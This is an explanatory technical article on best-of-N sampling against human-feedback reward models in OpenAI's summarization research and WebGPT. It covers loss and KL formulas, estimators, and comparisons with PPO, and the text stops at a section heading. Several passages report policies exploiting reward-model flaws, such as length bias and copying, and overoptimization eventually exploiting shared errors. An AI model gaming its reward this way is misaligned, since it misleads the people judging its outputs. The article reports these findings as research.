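# Best-of-N sampling against human-feedback reward models in summarization research and WebGPT

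## Reward models trained on human comparisons, and the two tasks

Best-of-N sampling is a method for improving a language model's answers without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The second model, called a reward model, is a language model that outputs a single number and is trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. OpenAI used best-of-N sampling, which its papers also call rejection sampling, in two research projects. The first, published in 2020, summarized Reddit posts. The second, WebGPT, followed in 2021 and answered questions using a text-only web browser. Best-of-N sampling outperformed reinforcement learning against the same reward model in WebGPT.

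A small case study of cultural bias in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure. It used 64 answers from the project's largest model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty of the answers contained the word "America" or "American", four described weddings of another named culture (two Croatian, one Indian, one Vietnamese), and eight noted that there is no standard wedding. The reward model scored every answer and gave the highest score to one which noted that there is no typical American wedding. Best-of-64 would use these scores to return that answer and discard the other 63. This does not change the language model, so any improvement has to come from the scores.

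### From a human choice to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the direct predecessor of the summarization project, reported that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. The later projects therefore asked people to choose between two answers.

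*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a randomly drawn pair of summaries of a post by a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas. Every treatment has failed except a drug called Comfortis, and she worries about its side effects. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist. Summary B opens with "Nothing has worked on our fleas", which is also not quite right, but it includes her request for information on Comfortis. A labeler first reads each summary without the post and writes down what it seems to mean, then reads the post and marks a 9-point scale running from confidence in A to confidence in B. If the mark falls on B's side, the training example consists of the post, the two summaries and the fact that B won. The labeler's degree of confidence does not affect the loss.

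To build the reward model, both projects started from the supervised baseline, meaning the model they had already fine-tuned on human-written examples. They replaced the final layer, which normally produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number that comes out when prompt x and answer y go in. For each comparison the loss is

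$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize the average loss over all comparisons, which is low when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. This is logistic regression on score differences. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which each answer has a hidden strength and the difference in strength determines the odds that one answer beats the other. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four answers, and their loss reduces to this one when there are only two.

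Under this formula, each extra point of difference in reward multiplies the odds that people will choose the higher-scored answer by e, about 2.72. With a gap of 1 point, the predicted chance that they will choose it is about 73%.

| Gap in reward | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored answer | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
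| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with very small edits, then measured how the reward changed. Two of these edits illustrate how the loss works. One changed whether the writer of a post about an old crush still likes the girl, and the reward rose by 0.64. Since σ(0.64) is about 0.65, the reward model predicts that labelers would choose the edited version 65% of the time. If the pair were used as a training example, with the edited version as the preferred answer, its loss would be 0.42. Another edit changed a single noun in a summary about a smashed phone, and the reward fell by 0.64. The predicted share for the edited version is therefore 35%, and the loss would be 1.06. The steepness of the loss equals the probability given to the wrong answer, which is 0.35 for the first pair and 0.65 for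 the second, so the mistakenly scored pair would have nearly twice as strong an effect on the reward gap during training.

Differences in reward work like differences in Elo ratings, which estimate the chance that one chess player beats another. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on people's choices between short video clips, made this comparison. The usual Elo conversion, given in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), uses powers of 10 and a divisor of 400, so one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

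Like a chess rating, a reward has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, and the model's predictions depend only on those gaps. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a matter of identifiability, since comparison data determine only differences in reward. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 2 therefore means that a summary scored 2 points above the average reference, which doesn't guarantee that it is good. The position of the zero hardly matters when choosing among answers to one prompt, because the choice depends only on their order.

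Human choices are noisy, which is one reason to predict probabilities. Two labelers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time in the summarization training data and 73% of the time in WebGPT. WebGPT also allowed ties. Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as half a win for each answer, so that the loss on a tie is smallest when the two scores are equal, and merged "much better" with "better". The reward model gets no information about why two people disagreed and has to fit one number to the judgments of the whole labeling pool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly calls the Bradley–Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The model's loss is still in use, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default objective for reward modeling on pairwise preferences.

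### Two ways to use the finished reward model

Once the reward model exists, it can stand in for a human judge at a small fraction of the cost, and engineers can put it to work before or after the policy is finished. (The policy is whatever produces the answers: a model alone, or a model together with a selection rule.)

In the first approach, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Both projects used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised baseline and writes an answer token by token, and the reward model scores the complete answer. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for those in answers that scored worse, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. Over many rounds, the policy shifts toward answers with high rewards.

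Pursued without restraint, this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a narrow range of answers, and its scores for very different ones may mean little. Both projects therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the baseline. In the notation of Stiennon and colleagues, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained produces answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the supervised baseline. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. If the policy is 22,000 times as likely as the baseline to write that answer, the logarithm is about 10. The penalty is the logarithm multiplied by β, so the answer loses about half a point of reward at 0.05, the value in the main summarization runs, and about a fifth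 of a point at WebGPT's 0.02.

The average of this logarithm over the answers that the new policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline. It measures how far the policy has moved from the baseline, giving the most weight to the answers that the policy now writes most often. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If the baseline gives each of two answers half the time and the policy gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gives the first answer, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the distributions can change the result. In the 90% example, swapping them gives about 0.51 nats.

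Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, whereas optimizing for reward alone could make them all follow a single pattern. It also keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. The formula doesn't specify how large the penalty should be, so choosing its size is a matter of judgment.

The second approach is best-of-N, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates several answers, the reward model ranks them, and the system returns the top one. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from the supervised baseline at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random each token choice is), and Nakano and colleagues drew 4, 16 or 64 answers. Best-of-N has no β, but the selected answers still drift from the baseline, by an amount given by a short formula in N. The two approaches also use compute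 at different times. Fine-tuning the larger summarization policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, after which each summary took no more compute to produce than before. Best-of-N needs no further training once the reward model is ready, but each answer it returns requires generating and scoring N candidates. A system can also combine the two approaches by drawing its N answers from a policy already trained with PPO.

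### The two tasks

| | Summarization, Stiennon and colleagues | WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A Reddit post of up to 512 tokens | A question, usually from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum |
| Answer | A short summary (references of 24 to 48 tokens) | A paragraph or more, with references |
| Human examples for the baseline | 123,169 posts with their authors' summaries, about 5% held out | About 6,000 browsing demonstrations |
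| Human comparisons | 64,832 | About 21,500 |
| Main policy sizes, in parameters | 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion | 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion |

Reddit users often end a long post with a one-line summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which gives researchers a large supply of human-written summaries they don't have to pay for. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts and filtered heavily, keeping only forums that a general reader could follow. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships or relationship advice. The researchers also deliberately kept the summaries within a narrow range of lengths, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and a policy could otherwise look better simply by writing more. They defined quality as how faithfully the summary conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. News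 articles were the more common test bed at the time, but copying an article's first three sentences already did very well, so there was little to learn from testing a better method on them.

Most of WebGPT's questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to research each question before answering it. At every step, the model receives text that includes the question, part of a web page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with one command: search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, or quote a passage. Quoted passages become references, and when browsing ends, the model writes its answer using the question and these references. The researchers excluded search results from Reddit and Quora to prevent copying.

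A pretrained language model cannot produce these commands in the right format, so the project needed demonstrations. Contractors answered questions through a graphical version of the same browser, at about 15 minutes a question, and the baseline, called the behavior-cloning (BC) model, learned to imitate their commands. Comparisons took about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours for the full set. Without doing their own research, contractors judged whether each claim had support from a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and then which answer was more useful overall. About 16,000 comparisons trained the final reward models, and the remaining 5,500 were used for evaluation. Only 56 contractors took part, and the five most active supplied about half of the data, so the WebGPT reward model reflects the preferences of a fairly small group.

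A sample takes far more work to produce in WebGPT than in the summarization research. A summary is a few dozen tokens, written in one go. A WebGPT sample is a complete browsing session of up to 100 actions followed by a written answer, so one best-of-64 answer may require as many as 6,400 web actions.

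## How best-of-N selection works and how far it shifts the output

To answer one prompt, a best-of-N system goes through four steps:

1. The system gives the prompt to the policy and sets a sampling temperature above zero.
2. The policy writes N answers independently, starting afresh each time without seeing its other attempts.
3. The reward model reads the prompt together with each answer and outputs a score.
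4. The system returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

In symbols, if the policy draws y₁ to y_N from the supervised baseline for prompt x, the system returns

$$y^{*} = \underset{y_k \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y_k)$$

where "arg max" means the answer at which the score is largest.

Temperature controls how much the N answers differ. A language model computes a number for every possible next token, and the sampling code divides these numbers by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so a summarizer would write the same summary N times and selection would have no effect. Higher temperatures give more variety, but also more bad answers. Nakano and colleagues chose 0.8 for WebGPT with the help of human evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues found that single summaries were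 best at 0 and used that setting in their final human evaluations, but they sampled at 0.7 for best-of-N. A typical candidate was therefore probably a little worse than the summary the same model would have written at 0, and selection had to make up that loss before it could improve on that summary.

### Only the order of the scores matters

Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If four candidates score 0.4, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.9, it selects the second, and it would still do so if we doubled every score or replaced each score r with eʳ. Stiennon and colleagues call best-of-N "invariant to monotonic transformations" and list this as an advantage for comparing metrics. They wanted to compare how summaries change when a system optimizes for a reward model or for ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with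 a human-written one. The two metrics use unrelated scales, but best-of-N doesn't require converting one into the other.

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. PPO maximizes the reward minus β times a penalty, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Squeezing the high scores together would also change the result, since PPO would gain less from moving a good answer to a very good one.

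Ignoring the size of the gaps also means that small errors in the reward model can determine which candidate the user sees when several have similar scores. In the example above, the winner leads the runner-up by 0.2 points, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer it only 55% of the time, but best-of-N always returns it.

### Each extra sample adds less

The second answer drawn has an even chance of beating the first, but the 64th has only a 1 in 64 chance of beating all the earlier ones. To see what this does to the score, suppose that the rewards of the answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution. The expected highest score among N draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is then:

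| N | Expected best score | Gain over the row above | Gain per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.061 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.58 | 0.012 |

Going from 1 answer to 4 raises the expected score by about one standard deviation and takes three extra samples, while going from 16 to 64 adds a little over half a standard deviation and takes 48. The gain in reward points depends on how much the scores of the policy's answers vary. Best-of-64 gains about 1.2 points on a prompt where their standard deviation is 0.5, and almost nothing where the answers are all nearly the same.

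Even if rewards aren't normally distributed, the best of N answers scores higher than one additional random answer with probability N/(N + 1), assuming no ties. This is because each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest reward. The probability is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98.5% for N = 64. These figures are based on scores from the same reward model that selected the answer, so they don't measure what people would prefer.

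### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-N sampling changes the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence between the new distribution and the baseline's has a simple formula. To derive it, we can describe each answer by its percentile u, the share of the baseline's answers that score lower. If every answer has a distinct score and a negligible probability, the percentile of a random baseline answer is uniform between 0 and 1.

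The best of N answers falls below percentile u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile, N uᴺ⁻¹. The baseline's density is 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of answers at percentile u by N uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 34 times as likely, while one at the 90th becomes about a twelfth as likely.

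KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that the system returns:

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du$$

Integration by parts shows that the last integral equals −1/N, which leaves

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| N | KL from the baseline, in nats | Share of baseline answers that become more likely |
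|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 37% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 1% |

When N is large, the divergence of best-of-N is nearly 1 nat less than log N. OpenAI's 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* discusses log N as a natural first guess, because best-of-N roughly takes the top 1/N of the distribution. The divergence would be exactly log N if the system kept sampling until an answer cleared a threshold that only one in N answers reaches. With best-of-N it is lower because some batches contain no answer from the top 1/N, and the system then returns a slightly lower-scoring one.

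The divergence grows logarithmically with N, so each fourfold increase in N adds only about 1.4 nats once N is large. Stiennon and colleagues used the formula to calculate the divergence of their best-of-N policies, which rose from 1.2 nats at N = 8 to 5.2 at N = 512. Their two main PPO policies reached 14 nats (the 6.7-billion-parameter model) and 18 nats (the 1.3-billion one). Best-of-N would need about 3.3 million samples per summary to reach 14 nats. OpenAI's post gives the example of 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 samples. A larger divergence isn't better in itself, and the post reports that best-of-N gains more per nat than reinforcement learning when the total divergence is small.

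The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is also never more than N, so best-of-64 can make any single answer at most 64 times as likely as it was. In the previous section's example, a PPO policy is 22,000 times as likely as the baseline to write some answer. Best-of-N would need at least 22,000 samples to raise an answer's probability that much.

The formula measures the distance from the distribution that the system sampled from, which for the summarization policies was the baseline at a temperature of 0.7. It therefore excludes the change caused by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7.

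### Why the formula is an upper bound

The derivation assumed that no single answer has a noticeable probability. But language models produce discrete text, and for some prompts one answer is very likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that log N − (N−1)/N is in general an upper bound on the divergence, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact.

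In a simple example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ᴺ. With N = 4 this is 1/16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As N grows, the policy approaches always giving the better output, so the divergence approaches a maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula has no such limit and gives 3.17 at N = 64. The win rate levels off at 75% instead of following N/(N + 1), because a sample from the original model is also the better output half the time, and those ties count as half a win.

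The error comes from treating one answer as if it were many. An answer with probability 1/2 occupies half of the percentile scale, say from 0.5 to 1. The integral counts a shift of probability toward the upper end of that range as movement away from the baseline, even though every point in the range stands for the same text. Beirami and colleagues write the difference for each answer as a positive multiple of a KL divergence, which is never negative, so any error in the formula must be an overestimate.

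The size of the gap depends mainly on N times the baseline's probability of the winning answers. If this product is far below 1, the system is unlikely to draw the same winning answer twice, and the formula is nearly exact. If it is far above 1, the gap can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues also show that the gap is at most 2N(N−1)δ when no answer has a probability above δ.

By this standard, the formula is usually accurate for long answers. Suppose that a summary has 30 tokens and that each had a 50% chance of being chosen. The whole summary then has a probability of about one in a billion, and if no other summary were more likely, the formula would be off by less than 0.001 nats at N = 512. The divergences that Stiennon and colleagues published are therefore probably close to the truth, though the best summary of a very simple post could be much more likely than this. WebGPT's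 answers are even longer. But when Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around N = 20.

They propose an estimate that uses the probability ε which the baseline gives to the selected answer, a number that the language model can compute directly:

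$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = q\,\big(K + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\big) + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon}$$

Here K stands for the original formula, log N − (N−1)/N, and q for (1−ε)ᴺ. The expression treats the selected answer as a single block at the top of the percentile scale and everything below it as continuous, so q is the chance that none of the N draws lands in the block. For the two-output model with N = 4, the expression gives an estimate of 0.50 nats and the original formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.46. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of this estimate is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

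The correction matters for comparisons with reinforcement learning. Researchers often plot each method's reward or win rate against its KL divergence, and a method looks better if it achieves more at the same divergence. Those who used the formula for best-of-N may have overestimated its divergence, an error that can only make best-of-N look worse than it is.

### Predicting quality without asking people each time

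Whether the answers have improved is a separate question, and the winning answer's score is a biased way to judge it. If 64 answers were equally good and their scores differed only because the reward model made random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner would still score about 2.3 points above the average, entirely because of error.

Nakano and colleagues dealt with this by training a second reward model on a separate part of the comparison data. The first, the training reward model, selects the answer, and the second, the validation reward model, scores it. In the example of 64 equal answers, a validation model whose errors were unrelated to the training model's would correctly give the winner an average score.

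The next step was to find the average validation score of best-of-n answers for many values of n. The direct method is to draw n answers, let the training model pick one, record its validation score and repeat. This is wasteful because each group of n answers yields only one score, and each new value of n requires new groups. The waste matters more in WebGPT, where producing each answer takes a whole browsing session.

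Their alternative, set out in an appendix to the WebGPT paper, draws a single pool of N answers to a question, with N at least as large as n, and considers every possible group of n answers from the pool. Sort the pool by training reward, from worst to best. The i-th answer wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such groups out of C(N, n) in total, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum of validation scores:

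$$\frac{C(n-1,\,n-1)\,v_n + C(n,\,n-1)\,v_{n+1} + \dots + C(N-1,\,n-1)\,v_N}{C(N,\,n)}$$

Here vᵢ is the validation score of the i-th answer in the sorted pool. Take a pool of four answers with invented scores, and let n = 2, so that there are six possible pairs:

| Rank by training reward | Training reward | Validation reward | Pairs it wins | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
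| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 4 (best) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3 | 3/6 |

The estimated validation score for best-of-2 is 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 2/6 + 1.0 × 3/6 = 0.75. Without further sampling, the same four answers also give estimates of 0.55 for a single sample, 0.85 for best-of-3 and 1.0 for best-of-4. The top answer's training reward of 1.9 affects these estimates only by ranking that answer first.

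Direct resampling would split the four answers into two pairs and average the two results, so the estimate would depend on how the answers happened to be paired. Averaging over all six possible pairs removes that source of chance, and the estimate remains unbiased because every pair is a fair draw of two answers. The advantage grows with the pool. With 64 answers, the direct method gets four separate groups of 16, whereas the weighted sum covers all of the roughly 490 trillion possible groups and takes only a sort and 49 multiplications. These groups overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent groups would. When n equals N, there is only one group and the two methods give the same result. Nakano and colleagues averaged the estimate over many questions to get a figure for the policy as a whole.

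The WebGPT researchers compared the validation reward model's predictions with human choices for best-of-n selection from their 175-billion-parameter behavior-cloning model and found good agreement up to n = 64. They did not find the validation model as reliable for policies trained with reinforcement learning. They also expected it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because it learned from the same kind of data as the reward model used for selection, and selection will eventually exploit mistakes the two share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later studied this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges.

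### What selection cannot add

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the policy has written. None of WebGPT's 64 answers about weddings focused on a Nigerian wedding, so even a perfectly accurate reward model could not have selected one that did. Best-of-N also can't merge the accurate opening of one answer with the clearer ending of another, or correct a mistake that appears in all N.

Best-of-N returns a suitable answer only if at least one of the N samples is suitable and the reward model ranks a suitable one first. If the policy produces a suitable answer with probability p, the chance that at least one sample is suitable is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 64 samples, that chance is 96% when p is 5%, but only 6% when p is 0.1%. Increasing N to 512 raises the 6% to 40%.

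Beirami and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that has five possible outputs, where the one with the highest reward has a probability of 1 in 10,000. As N increases, the divergence from the baseline soon levels off, because the system already returns the best of the four common outputs nearly every time. Over most of the range up to 10,000, extra samples use compute but change almost nothing. The divergence starts to rise again only when N approaches 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear among the samples.

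## Best-of-N in the 2020 summarization experiments

PPO was the main method of the summarization project. OpenAI's account lists four steps: train an initial summarizer, collect human comparisons, train a reward model, and fine-tune the summarizer with reinforcement learning. Neither these steps nor the headline results include best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues used it to generate summaries for labelers to compare and to test how well different metrics work as optimization targets. They also compared it with PPO in two sentences of an appendix.

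### How good the PPO summaries were

Labelers compared each model's summaries with those the posts' authors had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the rate was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model, it was about 70%.

The summaries that posters wrote of their own posts were not very hard to beat. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, they gave the posters' summaries a 7 only 23% of the time, compared with 20% for the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 45% for the PPO model of the same size. PPO improved every quality that labelers rated, especially coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary includes.

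Coverage is easier with more words, and the PPO models had learned to write summaries near the top of the allowed range of lengths. To estimate how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using only the identity of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols, the regression amounts to

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = s_A - s_B + c \,\log\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

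where s is a fitted strength for each policy, L is the length of its summary and c measures how much labelers favor length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted result for two summaries of equal length. This lowered the PPO models' preference rates by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The correction assumes that length has the same effect for every policy, but a separate plot of quality at each length also put the PPO model ahead throughout.

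Copying was another possible shortcut. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that labelers in the predecessor project preferred sentences copied wholesale from the input, so its summarizers learned to copy. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers more closely and kept checking their judgments. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model copied slightly less than its supervised counterpart. In its summaries, 46% of the word pairs also occurred in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

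The improvement carried over to news articles, which the reward model and the PPO policies had not seen in fine-tuning. Labelers gave the larger PPO model's news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts. A model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.4, but its summaries were about 70% longer.

### Supplying summaries for labelers to compare

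The researchers needed human judgments of the unusual summaries that an optimized policy writes, so they worked in rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model, used it to produce higher-scoring summaries, and sent some of these to labelers. They then trained the next reward model on all the data collected so far.

Best-of-N suited this process because, as Stiennon and colleagues put it, it is "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons, all involving authors' summaries or plain samples from a small supervised model. They then used it to pick the best of 8 summaries from a newer supervised model. About 4,200 comparisons containing these picks went into the training data for the second reward model. PPO summaries first entered the training data one round later.

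The researchers went on to use values of N up to 512. Adding up the label counts in the paper's appendix gives these totals for the final dataset:

| N | KL from the baseline, in nats | Comparisons that include a best-of-N summary |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 7,939 |
| 63 or 64 | 3.2 | 1,648 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 1,973 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1,193 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 328 |

Some comparisons are between two values of N, so the rows overlap. About 11,900 of the roughly 64,700 listed comparisons (18%) include at least one best-of-N summary, and about 14,700 include a PPO summary.

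It is unclear how much the best-of-N data helped, because Stiennon and colleagues do not report comparing otherwise similar reward models trained with and without it. They also say they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample and picked whatever seemed best at the time. Two thirds of the best-of-N comparisons involve best-of-8, a fairly gentle form of selection. The final reward model was therefore trained on many slightly improved summaries but very few selected from hundreds of candidates.

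### Testing ROUGE and the reward models

When Stiennon and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers usually evaluated summarizers with versions of ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem with scoring summaries by their word overlap with a reference. A 20-year-old is nervous about his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach, and asks for tips. His own 21-word summary is the reference. The supervised model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The PPO model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous. Each model's summary matches 11 of the reference's 21 words, so the two tie on the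 share of the reference they recover. The PPO model gets no credit for "nervous" because he wrote "terrified", and none for the cycling because he left it out.

A metric that works reasonably well on typical summaries may fail on the ones it scores highest, which are the ones a system optimizing for it will return. Best-of-N tests this directly. The researchers drew N summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, selected the one a metric scored highest, and asked labelers how that summary compared with the author's. They did this with ROUGE and three reward models, increasing N up to 2,048. The reward models were the final 1.3-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about three quarters as much data.

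Selecting by ROUGE did much worse than selecting by reward model. Labelers' preference for the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower rate than with any of the reward models, and the results suggested that quality fell faster after the peak. ROUGE also had an advantage no deployed summarizer could have, since computing it requires a human-written summary of the same post.

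Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often each metric chose the same summary as a labeler. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, so the task was close to the one a metric faces in best-of-N:

| Chooser | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B PPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 69% | 71% | 60% |
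| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3B reward model | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| The longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

On pairs from the PPO model, ROUGE predicted labelers' preferences no better than chance. Labelers also found these pairs harder, agreeing with each other 60% of the time, although that figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did, so it has little room to improve by this measure. Agreement with the majority of several labelers would be a higher standard.

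Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8.

A reward model can agree with people on average and still make consistent mistakes, so the researchers looked for such mistakes using summaries they had deliberately altered. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. Given a summary and an improved version that was shorter, it preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It also preferred a post's title pasted twice to the title alone in about 42% of cases. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people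 aren't asking for advice, the smaller reward model preferred the author's summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about two thirds of the time, while the larger model did so about a quarter of the time. If one of the candidates in best-of-N sampling has such a flaw, the bias can determine which candidate is selected.

### Parity with PPO at equal reward

Stiennon and colleagues call best-of-N "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it optimizes. Raising N increases the average reward of best-of-N summaries, and lowering the KL coefficient β does the same for PPO, so researchers can compare a best-of-N policy with a PPO policy that has the same average reward.

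The appendix reports that labelers judged such policies to be similar in quality, so the result doesn't favor best-of-N. It marks this result "not shown" in brackets and gives no preference rates, sample sizes or error bars. It also describes best-of-N as an "(inefficient) optimization technique".

The comparison at equal reward suggests that human readers found summaries with the same reward model score about equally good, whichever method produced them. If that is right, best-of-N can show how optimizing for a metric affects quality without a PPO run, which is how the researchers used it in the ROUGE experiment. The comparison also leaves out information that matters when choosing between the methods, such as which one can reach the higher reward and how large N must be to match a well-trained PPO policy.

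The methods did differ in how far they moved from the supervised baseline. At the same average reward, the PPO policy had the larger KL divergence, so some of its movement brought no extra reward. The two final PPO policies reached 14 and 18 nats, compared with 5.2 for best-of-512. But they optimized the final reward models, whereas best-of-512 used an earlier one. The appendix also lists three PPO policies trained against that earlier model, starting from the same 1.3-billion baseline, and these make a fairer comparison:

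| Best-of-N | KL, in nats | PPO coefficient β | KL, in nats | Comparisons between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 8 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
| N = 64 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| N = 512 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

In each row, PPO moved roughly three to four times as far as best-of-N. The researchers may have chosen these pairings for labelers to compare because the average rewards were close, but the paper doesn't confirm this or report which method won. With about 216 comparisons, the standard error on a preference rate near 50% is about 3.4 percentage points, so the comparisons could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method at the strongest settings.

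### What happened when PPO optimized harder

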